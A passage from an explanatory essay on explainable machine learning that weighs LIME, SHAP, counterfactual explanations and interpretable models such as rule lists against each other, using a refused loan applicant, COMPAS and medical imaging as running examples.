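| Card balance | −0.11 |
| Car loan | −0.03 |
| About 300 other features, none worth more than 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Our applicant's score | 0.61 |

"Your card balance lowered your score more than anything else" is true and easy to understand. The balance accounts for 0.11 of a difference of 0.28, or about 39%, and the balance and car loan together account for half. A full explanation would list another 300 items, which hardly anyone would read. *How can we trust opaque systems* (2025) discusses this as a trade-off between abstractness and faithfulness, and suggests that different types of explanation suit different purposes.

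How much the omissions matter depends on what the applicant wants to know. The card balance is a sufficient answer if she wants to know what would have got her approved. It is an incomplete account of how the bank judges people like her, because it leaves out more than half of the difference, and the missing features might include her postcode. A true explanation could still mislead her if she assumed the card balance was the only cause.

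### Can a false model give understanding?

Fleisher defends simplified models against what he calls the rationalisation objection. The objection is that a method like LIME can't give much understanding of a black box, because its linear model calculates something different and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because successful scientific models also misrepresent what they explain.

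One example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R as a constant. It is based on a model in which molecules do not interact, although real ones do. The van der Waals equation accounts for these interactions and is more accurate, but students still learn something about gases from the simpler law.

In another example, vampire bats feed companions that have failed to find blood. Biologists use a repeated game, in which sharing is beneficial in the long run, to explain how this could evolve. Their model assumes an infinite number of bats that reproduce asexually.

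Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that they make a model simple enough to grasp and let scientists isolate the pattern they care about. He adds that they can also show what makes no difference, by giving it an obviously false value such as zero. He finds the same benefits in LIME, which replaces a network with a weighted sum, ignores large changes to the input and greys out the unimportant parts of a picture. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) had already made a similar reply to Mittelstadt and colleagues, welcoming the likeness to scientific models as long as the models are adapted to their intended users.

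That condition is hard to meet when the user is a layperson. Sullivan argues that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealisations are. A physicist who sees molecular interactions set to zero understands that they are negligible here. If our applicant sees a chart showing her card balance and car loan, she can't tell whether her postcode made no difference or was left out because the chart had room for only two bars.

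Sullivan also describes a way to check an idealisation. On one influential view, a good idealisation distorts only things that make no difference to the result. A tester can therefore remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant, rerun the original model and see whether the decision changes.

In the table above, resetting the 300 minor features to the reference applicant's values raises the score from 0.61 to 0.75, and the bank approves the loan. Each feature is trivial alone, but together they matter more than the card. An explanation that mentions only the card and the car loan fails the test, even though both did lower the score. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested LIME or SHAP this way.

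A bad idealisation can also harm people who had no say in it. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute counted nitrogen from roads only up to five kilometres away, but nitrogen from farms much further. Sullivan recounts that this put too much of the blame on farms and that the institute later removed the simplification. The loan applicant is in a similar position, since the bank decides what to simplify and she bears the consequences.

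Requiring every listener to check an idealisation personally would be too strict. Fleisher notes that college students gain real understanding from Newtonian mechanics, though few of them have tested its limits. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) likewise argues that scientists need to justify their idealisations but don't always have to remove them. But students can rely on generations of physicists who had every opportunity to find faults in Newton's theory, whereas our applicant has to rely on the bank, which chose the explanation method and may keep its model secret.

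So the idealisation reply works well for developers, who can run the original model as often as they like, though Fleisher concedes that even for them successful uses may be rare at present. The reply would cover the applicant only if someone other than the bank tested the simplified model and told her what it leaves out. She needs an everyday explanation that a specialist has checked by scientific standards.

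### Causes and good reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model might not show how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that researchers establish a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its predictions the same way the world produces the outcomes.

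A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Asthma was a cause of the model's output, but it was a bad reason to delay those patients' treatment.

Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

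Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, had earlier argued that post hoc methods, which they call "insincere-by-design", often fail to give a system's actual reasons. LIME's linear model would also have refused the applicant, but the bank's model may have refused her for different reasons, and other explanations might fit the refusal equally well.

Nicholson Price, reviewing Babic and Cohen's article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2025, repeats one of their examples. If your date is late for a film and you get a merely plausible reason, you don't know whether to leave, buy tickets for a later showing or get the snacks. Someone denied parole faces the same problem with higher stakes. Babic and Cohen add that we usually need to know why someone acted before we can blame or praise them, and a reason that merely fits the decision is not enough.

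Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods do not supply good normative reasons either. In their example, an algorithm has placed a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney. To justify this, the people responsible would have to discuss how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether race played any part. A method that fits a simple model to a complex one does not track these moral considerations. They conclude that what matters to people is a right to a justification, and that we can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it.

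The argument about actual reasons goes too far in places. Babic and colleagues object that LIME's weights differ from one applicant to another. But the weights estimate how the model responds to small changes near one applicant, and that response can vary between applicants and still be a fact about the model. The bank's experiment with the cleared card also identifies a real cause of the refusal. Their criticism applies best to a fitted model that nobody has checked against the original.

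The argument about good reasons is stronger, because it holds even when an explanation is faithful. If the applicant's postcode lowered her score, an accurate explanation would give her a cause of the refusal without justifying it.

Researchers disagree about whether a justification has to mention what actually produced the decision. Babic and colleagues think it does not. They compare justifying a decision to hearing an appeal, in which the higher court reviews the reasons the trial judge gave and does not ask what really moved the judge, who may not know. Fleisher argues that the actual cause does matter. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her low income made default likely, he counts this as a genuine justification only if her income really led to the refusal.

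Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so what influenced the judge is sometimes relevant. Fleisher's condition seems right for the loan, because a bank with 300 facts about an applicant can probably find one that would justify refusing her, whether or not it affected her score.

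## Does a post hoc explanation show how the model behaves?

A post hoc explanation can be correct without letting its reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. For example, Lender A and a second lender, B, both look at the same two facts and approve anyone who scores at least 0.6, but Lender B ignores either problem if it is the only one.

| Income | Savings | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
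| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not low | Not low | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Low | Not low | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Not low | Low | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the refused applicant, who has both problems, Lender B's SHAP value for income is

φ(income) = ½ × (0.8 − 0.8) + ½ × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3

Savings get −0.3 as well, so she receives the same SHAP explanation from both lenders. If she then builds up her savings while her income stays low, Lender B would score her 0.8 and approve her, but Lender A would score her 0.5 and refuse her again. She cannot tell from the explanation which lender she is dealing with.

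The reason is that the score she needs cancels out of the SHAP formula. If c is the score of someone with only one of the two problems, each SHAP value is ½ × (c − 0.8) + ½ × (0.2 − c), which equals −0.3 whatever c is. She can infer from the two equal values that either problem alone would give the same score, but not what that score is.

LIME has the same problem. If it weights all four rows equally, its best linear fit for Lender B is 0.95 − 0.3 × (low income) − 0.3 × (low savings), which has the same two coefficients as the fit for Lender A. The fit is now off by 0.15 on every row. That error would reveal that the lenders differ, but a chart of the coefficients does not show it.

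A counterfactual explanation does better here, because Lender A's would change both facts and Lender B's would change only one. But these lenders distinguish only four kinds of applicant, and counterfactuals run into a similar problem with a realistic model.

### When an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues work out how general the problem is. Their definition starts with F, the set of all models the applicant thinks the bank might be using. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every model in F that would have given her a different one. Once she has the explanation, she can also rule out every model for which the explanation would have been different.

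The explanation is informative if this second step narrows down how the model might treat other people. More exactly, suppose we pick n other applicants at random and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if it has a chance above zero of shortening this list.

A faithful explanation does not necessarily show how the model behaves. If the bank explained a score of 0.61 by repeating the score, the explanation would be perfectly faithful to the model, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. Ruling out a few possible models is not enough either. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone in the same leaf, so its gradient is almost always zero. The applicant can use a gradient of zero to rule out trees that split exactly at her own income, but the remaining trees can still score any sample of other people in every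 way that was possible before.

Günther and colleagues prove the following results for tables of features.

| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | any differentiable function (one with a slope at every point), or any polynomial | the slope is bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast, or the polynomial has bounded degree and coefficients |
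| SHAP (marginal version) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is below a fixed limit |
| Anchors | a decision tree of any depth, when precision is below 1 | the tree's depth is below a fixed limit, or precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactuals | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | the tree's depth is below a fixed limit, or the score cannot change too fast and the bank also reports the counterfactual's score, or no closer counterfactual exists |

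Practical search methods may not meet the last condition for counterfactuals, because they look for a close alternative without guaranteeing that it is the closest. If it were the closest, the applicant would know that the bank would refuse anyone whose profile is more similar to hers than the counterfactual is.

For SHAP, the proof relies on the applicant's SHAP values depending only on the model's average score and its scores for people who share at least one feature value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n other applicants in a tiny leaf that contains nobody who shares a feature value with her, and then give them any scores without changing her SHAP values. This works even for a model that adds up one contribution per feature, the kind SHAP describes best. The applicant would learn exactly how much her 3,000 euros of savings contributed to her score, but nothing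 about how much 3,100 euros would contribute.

Limiting the tree's depth helps because it also limits the number of leaves, though the gain can be tiny. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 leaves. The applicant occupies one, so at most 1,023 other people can have a score of their own. A counterfactual takes up another leaf, which reduces that number to 1,022. That counts as informative, but Günther and colleagues stress that their condition is necessary for a useful explanation, not sufficient. The limit also helps the applicant only if she knows about it.

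Small models like those of Lenders A and B, which sort applicants into a fixed grid, are simple enough for SHAP to be informative if applicants of every kind exist. Strong correlations between features can change this. If income and savings always rise and fall together, for example, SHAP is uninformative even on a grid to a reader who already knows the model's average score, because SHAP values depend partly on how the model scores combinations of income and savings that no applicant has.

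Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. If the bank's decision tree could have any depth, a consumer group could gather SHAP charts from a thousand refused applicants and learn no more about the next applicant than it could from the thousand scores alone. This is true even if the bank is honest and computes every explanation exactly.

All this concerns what a reader can deduce with certainty. Banks don't usually try to build erratic models, so an applicant who guesses that more savings would help may well be right. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theory to future research. They think local explanations are still useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The result is more worrying for someone who has to act on one explanation and can't run the model to check it.

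### The impossibility theorem

An applicant often has a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether feature attributions can answer such questions. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

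Suppose a model uses only one feature, savings, and gives our applicant a score of 0.4 when the average is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution for her savings to be −0.1, the difference between her score and the average. It would be −0.1 whether saving a little more would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models with many features, any behaviour near the applicant can occur together with any attribution for a feature. They construct a model with both by keeping its behaviour near the applicant fixed and changing it further away, where some of the baseline cases lie. The proof requires the set of possible models to include these changed versions, and moderately large neural networks meet that requirement.

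They then treat the reader as someone running a statistical test. She has two hypotheses, say that her score rises with income and that it falls, and she has to choose between them using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she switches to the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Whatever rule she uses to read the attribution,

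specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives her 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. So no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst-case theorem might not matter much if the worst cases were rare. They proved that for the simple curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a random a, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a range of baselines.

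They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and computed attributions for 20 test cases. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction to see how the network's output changed. The two tasks were to determine whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

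SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people want to know what one pixel does. The tabular results are more relevant to a lender, although the experiments used small neural networks and lenders more often use boosted trees.

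The two sets of theorems about gradients are consistent because they cover different cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature of one applicant's data. Günther and colleagues call gradients uninformative for differentiable functions, but their result is about other people. A gradient is accurate in some neighbourhood of the applicant, but she doesn't know how small that neighbourhood is, and the next applicant may be outside it.

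Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model as many times as the answer requires. Lender A or B could settle our applicant's question with one extra run, using her real income and better savings. Harder questions take more runs. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature could move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. By their formula, five runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time if there is one feature, but it takes about 20,000 if ten features can vary together. A bank can run the model that many times for an audit, but an applicant usually can't run it at all.

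### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run into these problems when two methods give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

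The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. One covered 4,937 US defendants, with seven features each and a risk rating from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods disagreed even more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

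With photographs, the rank correlation between methods depended on what they scored. It was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

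Some of the disagreement in these 2022 findings is to be expected because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, many of the methods calculate different things. The lender's score, for example, is flat at 0.2 for savings up to 5,000 euros and reaches 0.5 at 6,000. For an applicant with 3,000 euros, the gradient is zero because a few more euros would change nothing. Her SHAP value is −0.3 if the reference applicant has 6,000 euros, and both results are correct. Sarpong and Commey are worried instead about a single method producing a different order when someone reruns it with the same settings.

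More recent results are mixed. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a credit model built from a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the model had only 17 features, so two random top tens would share about six. The methods agreed only loosely on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Pratama and Tseng compared overall rankings, so their figures don't measure how often the two methods would disagree about an individual applicant. In a benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), no attribution method was best under all conditions.

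*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods on German credit data as a practical indicator that an explanation is robust. Agreement can be a useful check on a developer's code or settings. But SHAP and equally weighted LIME agree exactly about Lender B, and both leave out what the applicant needs to know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, but agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

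Replacing the model can also change the explanation, even if the decision stays the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings usually agreed well between two tree-based models, but much less between a tree-based model and a linear one. Each explanation may still describe its own model correctly, but if a bank replaced one model with the other, an applicant could get the same refusal with a different main reason.

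*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for correlated features and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Suppose income and savings carry nearly the same information, so that one accurate model relies mostly on income and another mostly on savings. When the bank switches models, a feature ranking must either change or be wrong about at least one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

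### Saliency maps and random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the maps again. The new network had learned nothing, so if the original maps showed what the trained network had learned, the new ones should have looked very different. But some methods produced much the same maps as before.

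A map like this can look convincing if it highlights an object's outlines, because viewers expect the network to use them. But if every network gets the same map, no one can use it to tell a good network from a bad one. Günther and colleagues would call such an explanation trivial. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still give a wrong idea of what the network used.

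### Unstable explanations

Two people with almost the same data can get very different explanations. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther and colleagues give an example from a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) that predicts heart disease. They compared one patient with the 50 most similar patients in the data. According to the explanation method SHAP, age raised the predicted risk for some and lowered it for others, even among patients of nearly the same age.

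An explanation can be unstable because the model itself is unstable. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between a patient's score and a fixed baseline, so if the score jumps from one patient to the next, at least one SHAP value must jump too.

Stable SHAP values can be misleading too. For another heart disease model, the SHAP value for age rose steadily with age among similar patients. But when Günther and colleagues raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, his predicted risk went down. A doctor looking at the SHAP values for age would naturally expect it to go up. Changing his age had also changed the SHAP values of other features, which a chart for age alone does not show.

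Counterfactuals can be just as fragile. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a random forest predicts whether someone has a high income, and the counterfactual recommends working more hours. If the person worked even more hours than recommended, the prediction would switch back to low. Günther and colleagues chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

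### Explanation cards

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose adding a card to each explanation to state which conclusions the reader can safely draw. To design one for counterfactuals, they started with the assumptions a reader is likely to make. The 32-year-old who needs $14,000 in her account will probably assume that $15,000 would be fine too (monotonicity). She will also assume that the advice still holds if other things, such as her age, change a little while she saves (stability of the counterfactual). She may even assume that people much like her would get the same advice (stability around the input).

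The bank can check all three because it has the model. A counterfactual is stable if the bank can draw a box around it, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such that the model approves everyone inside. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box is informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. Stability around the input is also enough. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it only covers people who match the counterfactual on every feature except the one that increases, and a random applicant has almost no chance of being one of them.

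Their example of a loan card uses German data from the days of the Deutschmark. The bank has refused an applicant who has no savings, and it advises her to open a savings account and put at least 100 DM in it. The card adds the following:

- The advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, could lead to another refusal.
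- The same reason and advice apply to similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings.

The condition about the checking account shows why a card is useful. Someone trying to look more creditworthy might well open a checking account along with the savings account, and the plain counterfactual would not have warned her against it. The card doesn't explain this odd condition, but she can at least ask the bank about it. The card is also incomplete, because the age limit appears only in the part about similar applicants. An applicant of 26 can't tell whether her next birthday would affect the advice.

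The card for SHAP is more technical and meant for doctors. For each feature, it plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, with a line through them to estimate the feature's effect. Dotted lines above and below show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when that feature alone varies. If the dotted lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as a guide to how the prediction would change.

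Cards mean more work for the bank or hospital. Software can fill in a template, but someone first has to design a card for each explanation method and each group of readers, and then run the extra tests for every case. The loan card was easy to produce because the model was a single decision tree. Each leaf of a tree already has limits on the tested features, so the researchers could read the box from the leaf that contained the counterfactual. A random forest combines many trees whose limits overlap, so it is harder to find a large box in which the forest approves everyone. The example demonstrates the idea well, but it does not show that banks could produce equally clear cards for the complex models that most need them.

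Some explanations will also fail the tests. The stable box around a counterfactual may be so small that no real applicant could stay inside it. The card would then need a warning not to rely on the advice, which is better than false confidence but leaves the applicant without a usable explanation. She also has to trust the limits the bank gives her, since she can't run the model to check them.

Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users. They suggest studying what people infer from ordinary explanations and whether the cards reduce their mistakes. An applicant might read the first line about saving 100 DM and skip the conditions below it.

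## Should we explain the outcome or the process behind it?

A bank can explain a refused loan in two ways. It can start from the refusal and look for an explanation that matches it, as LIME does when it fits a weighted sum to the model's scores for inputs similar to one applicant's. Or it can report the steps that led to the refusal, as the expert system MYCIN did for its own conclusions when a doctor typed HOW. The first method can produce several explanations that match equally well, even though only one series of steps led to the refusal.

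For our applicant, that series of events has three parts.

| Process | What happened | Who could describe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's calculation | The function turned her features into a score of 0.61 | Anyone with the weights, if the model is small; perhaps nobody, if it is a large network |
| Training and design | Engineers chose the features and the type of model, and training set the weights | The engineers |
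| The institution's procedure | Managers decided what to predict and from which records, set the threshold at 0.70, and decided who could overrule the score | The managers, if they kept records |

Someone can understand one of these and know nothing about the others. A bank might publish a formula short enough to work out by hand but have no record of why its managers chose 0.70. Most of the debate about black boxes concerns the calculation.

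### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about matters such as bail and medical treatment should use interpretable models, so that nobody needs a second model to explain the first.

Suppose a bank uses a complex model f to make lending decisions and a simple model g to explain them. If g always matches f, the bank could drop f and use g to make the decisions. If g sometimes differs from f, its explanations are wrong in those cases, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and so they cannot trust the black box either.

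The bank has both models, so it can find the 100 applicants out of 1,000 on whom they disagree and withhold those explanations. The other 900 are harder, because g may reach the same decision in a different way. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the American data Rudin has worked with. A second model that used race could therefore imitate them quite well, but the explanation that someone "is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would misdescribe how the original model made its prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to the scores of the risk tool COMPAS. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

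Rudin's dilemma, like the similar argument from Afroogh and colleagues, does not affect an exact statement about part of the model, such as the effect of clearing the card. But she has another objection that does. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that are not in the data, so the judge needs to know what the score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. They could see it in a published formula, but not in a list of changes that would have lowered one defendant's score.

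Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each item, the chance of at least one error on a 130-item form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. On a three-item form, it is about 3%.

### COMPAS and the three rules

COMPAS, which a Wisconsin judge consulted when sentencing Eric Loomis, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and its formula is a trade secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, asked whether a short list of if-then rules could do as well. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

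share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a percent of the predictions to be included. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so the program discards whole groups of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best one so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions would score better on the training data.

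The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. The researchers trained and tested the program ten times on different divisions of the data, and most of the lists were the same as this one or close to it:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
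3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

On people left out of the training data, the rule lists correctly predicted whether someone would be charged again 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more as a "yes". Accuracy typically varied by almost two points from one test to the next, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Neither result is impressive, because about 46% of these people were charged again, and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

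On these data, courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula with over 130 inputs. But the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The rule lists also matched random forests, which is more relevant to complex models. But that is only one prediction problem, and a complex model has little to gain when the available facts predict the outcome so poorly.

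The rules have the advantage of being easy to criticise. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the list predicts he will reoffend because of his age and sex, and his lawyer can object. But they can't learn from the list why a new charge, rather than a conviction, counts as reoffending. The rules don't mention race, yet like COMPAS they wrongly flag Black defendants much more often than white ones. The researchers had to compare the predictions with what happened to thousands of people to find that out.

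Rudin suggests a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The effect of the first rule would depend on how often an equally good interpretable model exists.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

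Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for tables of meaningful features like the bank's. Recent tests on such tables mostly support her, with one important exception. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared many methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of four of these methods.

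| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Boosted trees (CatBoost) | Foundation model (TabICLv2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The first two methods are interpretable. Like logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a contribution from each feature, but it learns a curve for each one, so the effect of income can level off or reverse. The other two methods are opaque. Boosted trees are the type of model that UK financial firms use most, and the EBM comes within two points of them in every case. A tabular foundation model, a large neural network already trained on many other tables, beats the EBM by 1.4 to 5.1 points. For a lender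 with 100,000 applications a year, each point of accuracy lost means 1,000 more wrong predictions.

These tests used at most 1,600 training records per dataset, and a bank has far more, so its gap could be larger or smaller. They also used each dataset as given. Rudin objects to such comparisons because analysts who understand their model can go back and correct the data. When she helped to predict power failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the large gains came from finding errors in the data and reprocessing it.

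Other comparisons also find that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, found no strict trade-off on 20 tabular datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. One found that opaque models were more accurate on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, but only by a limited margin. The other found no trade-off on public policy problems, but also that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

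A bank that wants an interpretable model may have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably show which would do best. The methods that did the most to keep models small also took much longer to train.

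A model called "interpretable" can also explain less than the label suggests. An EBM for our bank would have about 300 curves, and someone would still have to choose which ones to mention to the applicant. Eisenberg and colleagues' own method comes within 1.1 points of the foundation model on average. It uses the foundation model to find similar past cases, then fits a weighted sum that makes the prediction for each new person. The applicant could check the sum exactly, but she could not see how her details had affected the choice of similar cases or the weights. A feature with a weight of zero might still have influenced the result.

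For images, the usual interpretable design is a concept bottleneck model. It scores an image for concepts that people can recognise, such as "curved beak", and then classifies the image from those scores alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with opaque classifiers that used the same image-processing network. On photos in 100 categories, the concept model got 85.5% right and the opaque one 91.3%. With the best image network tested, the scores were closer, at 96.1% and 96.6%.

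But high accuracy does not show that a model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and a common type of concept model still scored above 85%. It computed the concepts with one linear step and the answer with another. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, just as doubling and then tripling a number multiplies it by six, so the model could get the right answer whatever the concepts meant. When the researchers put a nonlinear step in between, irrelevant concepts lowered its accuracy by about 25 points.

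*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that classify bird photos. Classifiers given only people's descriptions of each bird identified the correct one of 200 species at most 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of concept models that supposedly rely on the same descriptions is over 70%. The descriptions contain errors, so a good model could legitimately do somewhat better than 37.5%. But Saralajew and colleagues also traced where the concept scores came from, and found models that scored the wings, body and tail using the head. Someone who read "striped wing" and checked the wing would be checking the wrong evidence. A concept model that does use its concepts therefore probably loses more accuracy than the published gaps suggest.

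For text, there may be no simple alternative. Leonelli argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Some researchers are trying to build concepts into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that routes its predictions through concepts, so developers can calculate directly how much each one contributed. As with the birds, they would still need to check that a concept means what its name suggests.

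### A defence from medicine

If a hospital does keep a black box, a post hoc explanation might still be better than none. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they still help doctors. Its best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced its output than when they saw the output alone. With the highlighting, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

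The researchers measured the result that matters to patients, which is a good reason to use the highlighting even if the highlights don't fully account for the network's calculation. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and judge whether there is a lesion, but a loan officer who hears that card debt lowered a score can't similarly check whether the applicant will repay. Even in medicine, explanations don't always help. Hatherley and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations made people rely on a system too much or perform worse than they did without them.

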